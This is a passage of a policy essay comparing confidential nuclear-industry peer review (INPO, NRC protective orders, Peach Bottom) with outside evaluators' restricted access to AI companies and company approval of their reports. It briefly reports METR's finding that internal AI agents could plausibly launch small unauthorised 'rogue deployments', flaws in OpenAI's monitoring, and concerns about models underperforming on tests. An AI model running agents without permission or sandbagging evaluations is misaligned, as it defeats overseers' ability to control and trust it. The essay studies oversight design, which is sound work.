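The Critical Mass group objected that agencies and companies could now collude by having companies volunteer information that the agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. Buckley answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

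Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. She did not deny that secrecy can encourage candour. Under the older test, which she wanted to keep, the NRC could still have won by showing that disclosure would impair the supply or quality of the reports. She objected that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough, without a judge asking whether the practice was reasonable. She also wrote that the reports would help show how well the NRC did its job, which is the kind of information the act is meant to make public.

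Ginsburg also warned about other industries. In an earlier case, a company had voluntarily given the Food and Drug Administration animal studies of silicone breast implants. The agency tried to withhold the studies, but a court ordered disclosure under the old test. Ginsburg observed that the studies reflected badly on the product, and that companies do not customarily release such information.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993. In *Argus Leader* (2019), it rejected the substantial-harm requirement that the D.C. Circuit had kept for compelled information, so the distinction between compelled and voluntarily submitted information now matters less.

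The ruling is weak evidence for the first premise, since the judges assumed it. GAO's inquiries added little evidence. INPO officials told GAO that disclosure would make utilities less open and more defensive, and lead them to aim for the legal minimum. When GAO asked the NRC's staff, they pointed to INPO's position and the trial judge's 1990 ruling.

INPO's last point is the most persuasive. A plant can fall short of a standard of excellence and still be well within the law, and a newspaper reader may not notice the difference. A utility that has to defend every shortfall in public has good reason to ask for an easier standard. But this justifies secrecy only for shortfalls above the legal minimum, and it is a poor reason to hide a serious hazard.

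### Whether private reviewers found more

Some NRC inspectors who went along on INPO's first evaluations told GAO that the evaluations were similar to the NRC's own inspections but more comprehensive. The inspectors belonged to a competing programme, in which the NRC sent special teams to examine how well plants managed their operations. The number of plants they visited rose from three in 1979 to ten in 1981. The NRC then cut the programme to between three and six plants a year, partly replacing its own inspections with the industry's.

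Other NRC staff, however, told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors at the plants already knew about any significant safety problem in them. None of these staff could name a case in which an INPO evaluation had led the NRC to follow up a safety concern. If they were right, private review added little on the most serious hazards, even if it improved everyday standards. But Congress had asked GAO whether the NRC was relying on INPO instead of its own inspections, so the staff had reason to play down what they learned from it.

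Neither account isolates the effect of secrecy. INPO's evaluations may have been comprehensive because its reviewers had enough time and knew the work. To tell, one would have to compare them with evaluations by equally skilled reviewers whose reports were public, and INPO has no such counterpart.

A few early evaluations did become public. An NRC response to a Freedom of Information Act request lists INPO's reports on Browns Ferry (1982), Hatch (1983) and Fort St. Vrain. They give an idea of what INPO wrote, but three reports are too few to show how staff would behave if they expected every report to be published.

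### Peach Bottom: a private warning that failed

INPO's reviewers found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group that cites *The Nuclear Monitor*, their December 1985 evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. They also noted that several non-licensed operators had been reading unauthorised material.

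INPO's president, Zack Pate, followed this up with a letter putting direct peer pressure on John Everett, chairman of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. Pate called its standards "unacceptably low" and warned that poor radiation controls could spread contamination beyond the site. He also said that the pattern would not change without Everett's personal acknowledgement.

It did not work. According to *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC received information on March 24, 1987, that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO had completed its evaluation 15 months earlier. Its criticisms, as the watchdog group reports them, do not mention sleeping operators, but they describe a plant where this would not be very surprising.

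The NRC's later evaluation of the company's restart plan blamed management as well as the operators, citing the failure of plant and corporate managers to identify and correct the problem (NRC, 1988). In 1989, before the vote to allow a restart, NRC chairman Lando Zech said that managers had either not known about the conditions or had condoned them (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). After Pate's letter, the company's chairman could not easily claim ignorance, at least about the general state of the plant.

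Peach Bottom therefore supports the first two premises and counts against the third. But the NRC's own warnings had also failed. In June 1986 the NRC had fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators, and its top staff official had written to Everett about their complacent attitude. The company had ignored or mishandled both the fine and the private letter, so publishing INPO's evaluation might not have changed its behaviour.

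Even the shutdown took time to have an effect. The NRC complained that the company's first response failed to acknowledge the depth of its problems, and that a comprehensive plan arrived in April 1988 only after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations. INPO was probably one of these, since Pate had sent another letter that January about INPO's history of evaluating the plant and what he called serious performance problems. John Austin (1988) of Philadelphia Electric forwarded the letter to the NRC, saying that it raised no new substantive issues.

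By this point, Pate was calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert. The final plan brought in new managers and strengthened oversight. INPO deserves some credit for this, but the NRC used powers that INPO did not have. By then the company could not restart its reactors without the NRC's permission, and the agency also proposed a record fine of $1.25 million and individual fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

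We cannot judge from one failure how often private warnings work. Pate's letters became known because Peach Bottom became a scandal. When a utility reads a critical evaluation and quietly repairs a pump, outsiders see nothing, so the public cases probably make INPO look worse than it is. On the other hand, some utilities may have ignored their evaluations and been lucky. Rees's interviews are useful because the people interviewed knew about the quiet cases, but they had reasons to speak well of a system they had helped build.

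### Davis-Besse: a review nobody outside can check

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel. INPO periodically evaluates every US plant, so its reviewers had visited before the discovery. Their visits did not prevent the damage, possibly because staff kept quiet despite the promise of secrecy, because reviewers did not see the significance of what staff told them, or because managers ignored a warning from INPO. Only the first explanation would suggest that secrecy failed to make staff open with reviewers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because INPO does not publish its plant evaluations.

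An earlier failure at the same plant is easier to analyse, because the NRC itself did the review that preceded it. In the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system. A special NRC team had inspected the plant in the summer of 1984 but did not detect the potential for such extensive failures. NRC staff explained to GAO that these inspections focused on management controls. The NRC replaced them with inspections that examine the hardware of a particular safety system in depth, from design to testing.

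GAO could publish this account of how the NRC's inspections had failed and what the agency changed. INPO may have examined its own evaluations just as critically after 2002. If so, its members could benefit from the lessons, but other industries that want to copy INPO would not have access to them.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The evaluator METR tried a similar bargain with AI developers in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their systems were improving.

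METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest redacted or anonymised. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved any information for publication. METR then wrote a single public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

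METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. It needed non-public information about the companies' monitoring to reach this conclusion. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) calls its study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. The private access clearly gave METR evidence that an ordinary customer would not have had.

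The pilot supports only a modest version of the first premise. Companies seem more willing to share information when they can withhold particular facts and withdraw without a public dispute. But they cooperated without a veto over the whole report, and METR says it had both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. If companies shared information only in return for control over the final text, one would expect access to fall as that control weakened. They may have cooperated because they wanted to help or thought that refusing would look bad.

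In exchange for this access, METR accepted less informative reporting. It removed some details that supported its key claims, and noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR disclosed these choices and says it stands by its conclusions. It also says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

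The executive summary names the participants but not the company behind any particular weakness. Its conclusions concern internal AI agents in general, and METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. However, an appendix includes material that Anthropic shared and the results of METR's separate test of Anthropic's monitoring. A reader can therefore learn something about individual companies but will struggle to tell which of the four has the most to fix.

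Because companies can leave silently, even the list of participants is less informative. Four companies completed the process, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started it and left after seeing its private report. INPO reviews every plant, so its critics at least know which plants it reviews.

### The pressure that AI developers lack

In the nuclear industry, INPO's members cannot easily ignore its private findings. AI developers have given METR similar access, but they are under much less pressure to act on what it finds.

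Every US reactor operator belongs to INPO, and its evaluations recur regardless of how the last one went. METR's pilot was voluntary, and METR describes its plan for a similar exercise in late 2026 as tentative. INPO also requires a written response on each area for improvement and checks it at the next visit. METR's account of the terms mentions no such duty for the AI companies.

INPO measures plants against performance objectives that all its members know. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' trade body, wrote in August 2025 that standards for third-party assessment did not yet exist and that its members often differed in their aims and approaches. An AI chief executive who hears that a rival did poorly in an assessment may therefore not know what standard the rival failed to meet.

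AI developers also have less reason to put pressure on each other than US utilities did in the 1980s. A disaster at one developer could bring strict rules for all, but developers also compete directly for customers and staff. Most of the utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by helping a neighbour improve. An AI developer that learned of a competitor's weakness might prefer to exploit it, which is one reason for METR to keep its private reports separate and avoid comparisons. That precaution also prevents the companies from shaming each other into doing better.

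METR's account also mentions no insurer that, like NEIL, would read the private reports and bear some of the cost if the company ignored them. No US agency licenses the most capable AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Philadelphia Electric could disregard Pate for a while, but it could not restart Peach Bottom without satisfying the NRC. An AI company that disregarded a private report from METR could keep running its models, and METR would learn whether the company had fixed anything only if the company let it back in or told it.

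## Seeing the data without being free to repeat it

An assessor with restricted access may normally inspect data and base arguments on it in an agreed setting, but may not copy it or repeat it elsewhere. The NRC inspectors who read INPO's evaluations at the plant had an unusually strict form of this access.

Restricted access mainly prevents leaks through loss or theft. If a reactor drawing never leaves the company's computer, an assessor cannot lose it on a train and a thief cannot steal it from the assessor's office. Restricted access gives less protection against an assessor repeating what they remember. Nobody can memorise a large computer model of reactor fuel, but an assessor could tell a rival in one sentence that a training method failed, so the company still depends on the assessor's discretion to protect short secrets.

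The assessor's assurance could still be empty, since people who have not seen the data cannot check the conclusion. How much this matters depends on who hears the assessor's argument. A judge who can refuse a licence may act on evidence that the public never sees, but if only the company hears the argument, the company decides what to do about it.

### An intervenor's route to the documents

A citizen group that wants to contest a reactor licence may need protected documents before it has any right to them. To join the hearing, it must show standing (an interest that the decision could harm) and raise at least one specific, supported objection (a contention). The evidence for the contention may be in a confidential file, but normally only parties to the hearing can demand the other side's files.

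The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interlocutory Review of Rulings on Requests by Potential Parties* (2007), a proposed rule on appeals, describes the procedure the agency had drafted to solve this problem. The procedure covers two kinds of material. Sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information includes proprietary, confidential commercial and some security-related documents. Safeguards Information consists of security details of nuclear sites that are unclassified but have stricter legal protection.

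The group first writes to the NRC to identify the licensing action, explain how it could harm the group's interests, name the person who would read the documents, and explain why that person needs them to take part meaningfully. The NRC's staff then decide whether the group is likely to establish standing and has shown a need for the documents. If they grant access, they set out the conditions in a draft protective order and an affidavit of non-disclosure, a sworn promise by the reader.

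The 2007 proposal left the time limits to be set in the access procedures and the hearing notice. The standard order that the NRC later attached to such notices gave a group 10 days from publication to ask for access and the staff 10 days to answer. If the staff refused, the group had 5 days to challenge the decision. A group that got access had 25 days to file contentions based on the documents, or until the general deadline for contentions if that was later. Ten days is very short for volunteers who first have to notice the announcement and find an expert.

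For Safeguards Information, the reader must also have a "need to know" and the technical competence to use the material in a contention. The NRC checks the reader's trustworthiness through fingerprints, a criminal record search and a credit check. Because this can take several months, the NRC planned to let likely intervenors start the check before it announced a hearing. The competence test is sensible because showing security plans to someone who cannot interpret them adds risk without producing useful criticism. But it also means that a group without a qualified expert cannot see the material.

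A group can challenge a refusal before a judge. This matters because the staff who make the first decision usually also take part in the hearing, often to defend their own review of the application. The 2007 proposal added an immediate appeal to the NRC's commissioners. An appeal at the end of the case would often be useless, because a group that cannot read the documents may never get a contention admitted. The other side could also appeal, arguing that the judge should have refused some or all of the access.

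Once the reader has signed, the group can use the material in filings that go only to the judges and to people covered by the protective order. The judges can discuss it in closed session. An expert who thinks the applicant used the wrong temperature in a calculation can tell the judges exactly where the mistake is and question the applicant's witnesses about it.

The expert cannot tell the plant's neighbours what is in the protected file, though, and those neighbours may include most of the group's own members. If the lawyer recommends dropping a contention because of something in the file, members who have not signed the affidavit have to take the advice on trust. The arrangement still has a real advantage over a private review, because someone with a reason to look for mistakes has read the evidence and put the objection to people who must rule on it.

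The NRC uses a different procedure when a plant changes owners. The applicant and the group first try to negotiate a confidentiality agreement or a proposed protective order. If they fail, either may ask for an order. This is closer to the private contracts between AI companies and assessors, except that a tribunal can settle the terms.

### Mothers for Peace and the closed hearing

The NRC may consider a protective order too weak even when a group is willing to accept it. This happened to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizen group that opposed a plan to store used reactor fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

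In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the NRC could not refuse outright to consider terrorist attacks in its environmental review of the storage site. The NRC's staff then wrote a new assessment, using information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies to choose attack scenarios they considered plausible. They estimated that the nearest resident would receive a radiation dose of less than 5 rem, the annual limit for US nuclear workers, and concluded that the storage would have no significant effect on the environment.

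The public could read the dose estimate but not the details of the scenarios. Mothers for Peace feared an attack that would set fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding and spread radioactive material over a wide area. Because the published doses were so small, the group inferred that the staff had not considered such a fire. It asked for the security studies behind the assessment. Because some could be classified or sensitive, it proposed to use them only in a closed hearing.

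The NRC agreed to part of this. It ordered the staff to list their sources and to state which Freedom of Information Act exemption applied to each withheld document. A presiding officer then reviewed the exemptions and the completeness of the list. The group could dispute the exemptions using the list and the public record, but it could not read the exempt documents.

The NRC refused to hold a closed hearing, saying that a meaningful hearing on possible attacks would require substantial disclosure of classified and Safeguards Information. It also judged that the risks of spreading security information outweighed any benefit, "even under protective order".

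The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2011) wrote that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the review, contains no right to a hearing and makes public disclosure subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In a 1981 case about a Navy facility in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, the Supreme Court had decided that an agency may have to consider environmental effects while keeping its analysis secret. Mothers for Peace argued that a party in a closed hearing is different from the public at large, but the court replied that the 1981 decision made no such distinction.

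The Atomic Energy Act grants interested people a hearing but does not prescribe how the NRC must run it. The court concluded that neither act required a closed hearing, that the choice was therefore within the NRC's discretion, and that the NRC had exercised it reasonably.

Thomas accepted that the NRC might have procedures for closed hearings and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right security clearances. This did not change the result, because no law required the NRC to use those procedures. The group had also not contested the exemptions, so the court assumed that the NRC had properly withheld every document. The ruling allows the NRC to refuse a closed hearing in a case like this, but it does not establish that protective orders are unsafe or that the NRC could never hold a closed hearing on security.

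The staff told the commissioners that they knew about zirconium fires and that the fires did not change their conclusion. The commissioners said they would act as a check on the staff's analysis. The court accepted that the NRC had considered the evidence from Mothers for Peace. But the group suspected that the staff had chosen the wrong scenarios, and because of the refusal it never got to check the staff's answer against the list.

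The NRC had a serious reason for caution, because a list of the attacks that the government considers plausible, with their likely consequences, could help someone plan an attack. Every additional reader increases the risk a little, but it is much less clear how much a lawyer or an expert with a clearance adds. The court's opinion mentions no earlier leak by anyone who had read documents under a protective order, and the court did not require the NRC to produce an example.

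### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, accepted restricted access at OpenAI in a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The pilot was separate from the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Each organisation sent one researcher, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The researchers could examine OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

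These conditions protect strongly against bulk copying, because the researchers had no laptop to lose and no archive of OpenAI's code to secure after they left. But escorts and company devices can also let the company see which files interest the assessor, and an employee may say less to an outsider when a colleague is in the room. No public evidence shows that either problem affected the pilot.

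OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report. The public received only a broad summary, as METR and Redwood had agreed beforehand, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. In its Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

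The pilot was meant to show what deep access for outside researchers could look like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which summarises a CNBC report. It is fair to judge the pilot mainly by that aim. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The two researchers had much better access than an intervenor at the NRC. They could explore a working system and question the people who ran it, while an intervenor has to request particular documents and justify each request. But an intervenor's closed filing goes to judges who must respond to it, and the pilot's published terms mention no outside authority that would receive the 61 pages. METR and Redwood reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its safeguards in live use,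 and they said they had not verified this.

A regulator with a duty of secrecy could have read the long report and compared the public summary with it.

### Running the check where the data is

Escorts and company laptops are necessary because a person has to look at the data. Secure computing can answer some questions without anyone looking at it. The company and the auditor agree on a check, and a computer runs it on the protected data and releases only the result.

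Take the invented auditor who wanted to know how many of a company's safety alarms had waited more than a day for review. With secure computing, the audit could work like this:

1. The company and the auditor write a short program that counts the late reviews, and both sign it.
2. They load the program into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read.
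3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it. The auditor compares this with the fingerprint of the agreed program. Changing a single line would produce a different fingerprint.
4. The company encrypts its incident records so that only the sealed program can open them.
5. The program releases the agreed result, "9 of 40", and nothing else.

The auditor never holds any records, and the company cannot secretly change how the program counts. The two sides can also limit how much information the program releases. If it returns one yes-or-no result a week, it reveals at most 52 bits a year, far too little to reconstruct a model or a reactor design.

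Small answers can still reveal a secret if the auditor combines them. Suppose the program reports nine late reviews across all the records, then eight when the March 3 record is excluded. The auditor can then tell that staff reviewed the March 3 incident late. The company therefore has to assess each new question together with the answers it has already released.

Some questions require judgement, such as whether an employee responded adequately to an alarm. An AI model inside the sealed environment could read the records and decide, but it might be wrong. The company would then need a way to appeal without revealing the record, perhaps by having the model answer a second agreed question with more context. If the model is publicly available, the company could also cheat by testing different wordings on its own copy until it finds one that makes a bad record look good.

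If the hardware is sound and the model has not made a mistake, the result proves only that the agreed check gave this answer on the data the company supplied. If the company loaded only favorable records, the sealed program would still count them correctly, and the result would not reveal that others were missing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats verifying the inputs as a separate task from keeping them private.

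A company can make this kind of selection harder by publishing a fingerprint of its incident log every day, before it knows what the auditor will ask. If it later deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the published fingerprint. However, the two would still match if staff had never recorded the incident. To detect that, someone has to visit the company, trace how alarms reach the log, and look for systems that bypass it.

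Secure computing is therefore most useful between visits. An assessor on site can find out which questions matter and confirm that the program receives the right data. The program can then repeat the check every week without anyone reading the records. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. A year later METR had a staff member working inside Anthropic, so on-site evaluation was more feasible than it had seemed, at least for short visits by a few people.

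### How often assessors leak

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would not stop an evaluator from moving to a rival later, and it would make comparisons between companies harder in a field with few qualified assessors. Reuters mentions no case in which an evaluator took secrets to a competitor.

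There is no good public count of leaks through outside assessors in either nuclear power or AI. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring, but companies have little reason to publicise a leak. Stolen ideas are also hard to trace, because a rival that adopts a training method after hearing about it looks much like one that thought of it independently.

There have also been few deep assessments of AI companies, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that leaks are rare. Suppose assessors had completed 20 without a leak. If each one had carried a 14% chance of a leak, which most companies would find unacceptable, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20.

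The closest documented cases in AI are two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed about itself. In March 2026 attackers broke into a researcher's server, stole a key to public AI models, and used about $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive company information, and METR and its security consultant found no sign that the attackers had got beyond the stolen key.

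The incident in May was more worrying for companies that share secrets. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database of evaluation results to the internet. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information. It describes both incidents as near-misses.

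These incidents are a good argument for keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The exposed data was on METR's systems because METR had tested models remotely and stored the results. Material that an assessor reads only on a company's laptop cannot leak from the assessor's database. The incidents are much weaker evidence for a long duty of silence, because nobody at METR had tried to reveal anything.

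Known theft in the nuclear industry has also occurred without an auditor's involvement. In May 2014 US prosecutors announced an indictment of five Chinese military officers for hacking Westinghouse, the reactor vendor, and several other organisations. They alleged that in 2010, while Westinghouse was building reactors in China, one of the officers stole technical specifications for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing within the plant. He allegedly took senior managers' emails as well. These remain allegations, but they describe an attack on the company's own computers, which no agreement with an auditor could have stopped.

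A company's own employees can also pass on information without permission. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The violations OpenAI alleged were by employees, so the case does not show that an assessor leaked anything. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors may learn less from staff even when their formal access stays the same.

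Assessors also need habits that prevent careless remarks, since no laptop policy can control what people remember. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, about betting on public prediction markets, and about confirming that they do not have access to something, because this narrows down what they do have. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses but has not published the number.

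These habits also limit what the public can learn from METR's staff. Staff may comment on a company using only public information, and METR asks them not to make sweeping statements outside official communications, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. The rule makes sense because a listener could infer something about unreleased models from a confident answer. But when a journalist or legislator asks how advanced the companies' models are, the people who have seen the most recent ones have to answer as if they had not seen them.

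## Company approval before publication

The company usually reads an assessor's report before publication. Companies and assessors both call this step "review", which can mean that the company corrects factual errors, removes confidential details, or decides whether the report is published at all.

### Correcting, removing and refusing

A right to correct facts lets the company point out mistakes, but the assessor decides whether to change the report. An outsider who has spent three weeks with an unfamiliar monitoring system will probably misread some of it, and the engineers who built it are most likely to notice the errors.

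A company with the right to remove confidential details can take them out of the report even if the assessor objects. For example, it can remove the size of a training run if the contract makes that number confidential. The assessor still controls the rest of the text, including the conclusions.

Under prior approval, the auditor may publish only what the company has approved. A company with this power has little need for the powers to correct facts and remove confidential details. Suppose an auditor writes that staff "repeatedly ignored" late alarms, and the company would prefer "did not always meet the target". The original phrase is accurate and reveals no secret, so the company could not use those other powers to change it. With prior approval, it can offer to approve the softer version today and ask for another month to consider the original. The auditor has other findings that people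 ought to see soon and will probably accept, which lets the company truthfully say that it has never blocked a report.

A company can influence a report even if it cannot veto publication. OpenAI had a right to redact METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident, and Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. Assessors would presumably make more such allowances if the company could refuse publication.

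### From METR's early pilots to a written clause

METR had no right to publish its first work on companies' models. In early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. After some people took this for an audit, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

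One of its reasons was confidentiality. All of the work was under NDA, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would inform release decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, the document published with the model, that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model and had not seen the final version.

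By November 2025, OpenAI had contract terms that allowed non-commercial publication on two conditions, according to excerpts it published. The text may not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and the assessor must submit it for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

OpenAI's approval condition covers even texts that contain no secrets. A ban on disclosing confidential information and a chance to check the draft would be enough to protect OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit approval to these two grounds. It also sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and offers no way to contest a refusal. OpenAI published only parts of the contracts, so the full versions may contain such terms.

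Another, more permissive excerpt exempts non-commercial research results from confidentiality if they come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. An assessor who cannot publish a pre-release result could therefore repeat the test on the public model. METR already tests some models without help from their developers, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two DeepSeek models from early 2025 among METR's assessments. But a repeat test comes after the model is in use, and it cannot replace a test that needs a helpful-only model or other non-public information.

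### What OpenAI's approval changed in two METR reports

METR has described in some detail the review of two of its reports, including its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the organization had redacted details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of these redactions affected the conclusions or the tone. He also considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as a robust formal oversight document.

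The checklist contained OpenAI's answers to METR's questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that these answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The conclusion therefore rested partly on statements by OpenAI whose exact wording readers could not see. An answer such as "we did not train the model to do badly on these tests" may be reassuring or nearly worthless depending on a qualifying phrase. METR had read the full answers and could take such phrases into account, but readers had to trust that it had done so.

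The other report concerned gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI had tried to make dangerous before releasing it. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and stated at the top of the report that its NDA required OpenAI to review and approve the text. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated nine.

One urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state clearly when it would classify a model as having "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework treats a model as dangerous. METR reported that OpenAI had not published clear criteria. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI approved publication of this account, which is good evidence that it does not use its approval power to remove every criticism.

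But the one material edit was to METR's discussion of the missing criteria, which had originally compared the published version of OpenAI's paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied and says its conclusions did not change. Readers can still see that the criteria were missing, but not what OpenAI changed after outsiders had read the draft, which might have shown them something about how it responded to criticism.

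OpenAI had also limited the report's scope before METR wrote it. Recommendations could cover only additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and they had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the model. A company that sets such a narrow scope is less likely to receive a report it would want to refuse to approve.

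Both accounts suggest that OpenAI used its approval power lightly, and there is no sign that either is false. But they are weak evidence about company approval in general, because only approved reports can include a note about what the company changed. If a company refused to approve a report under a contract like this, the public might never hear of it.

### The October 2026 talks

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both appeared to give up control over the text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

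Two people familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluation told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had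 made major redactions.

The accounts from Reuters' anonymous sources and the companies' on-the-record statements do not necessarily conflict. A company can ask for strict control and later settle for less, or it can keep an effective veto through a confidentiality clause. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means a short list of secrets, this is an ordinary right to remove details. If it includes the evaluator's own work product, as in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the company can block almost any sentence in the report, even though the contract does not give it approval over the text.

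Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators has some merit, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand the systems and to reveal something without realising it is secret. But the company can address these risks with a right to comment on the report and a right to remove secret details from it. Prior approval adds protection mainly when the newcomer refuses to correct a mistake, since the company may be unable to rebut a false claim about a secret system without revealing how the system works. A neutral expert who could see both sides' evidence might settle such a dispute without affecting the rest of the report.

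The arrangement also gives the company's approval the most influence over the evaluators whom a refusal would hurt most, since they need a good working relationship to get better terms next time. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator while the two were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Reuters did not say whether Anthropic would treat Faculty as a new evaluator.

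### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much these terms can matter to a reader. Suppose well-informed people think a certain kind of system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. An assessor gives a safe system a clean report with probability 0.9 and otherwise raises a false alarm. With an unsafe one, the assessor misses the problem and gives a clean report with probability 0.3.

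Suppose there are 1,000 such systems, of which 800 are safe and 200 are not. If every report is published, 720 of the safe systems and 60 of the unsafe ones get a clean report. A reader who sees a clean report can then infer that the system has a 0.92 chance of being safe (720 out of 780). The table compares this arrangement with two that give the company more control.

| Arrangement | Safe systems with a clean report | Unsafe systems with a clean report | Chance that a system with a clean report is safe |
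|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor, and every report appears | 720 | 60 | 0.92 |
| Three independent assessors, and readers learn only that one report was clean | 799 | 131 | 0.86 |
| One assessor, and the company has half of all adverse reports edited to read clean | 760 | 130 | 0.85 |

A company that hires three assessors can obtain a clean report on an unsafe system without altering anyone's findings. Each assessor has a 0.3 chance of missing the problem, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 0.66. The company can then publish that assessor's report without disclosing the others. If readers could see all three reports, the chance that the system was safe would be 0.99 if all were clean, but only 0.20 if one were clean and two were adverse. Readers who see only one clean report can't tell these cases apart. The calculation assumes that assessors err independently, but real assessors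 who use similar tests would often make the same mistakes.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.85 means that the chance that the system is unsafe rises from about 8% to about 15%. That chance was 20% before anyone wrote a report, so editing has removed more than half of the reassurance that an honest clean report would give. Readers who do not know about the editing will still put the probability that the system is safe at 0.92.

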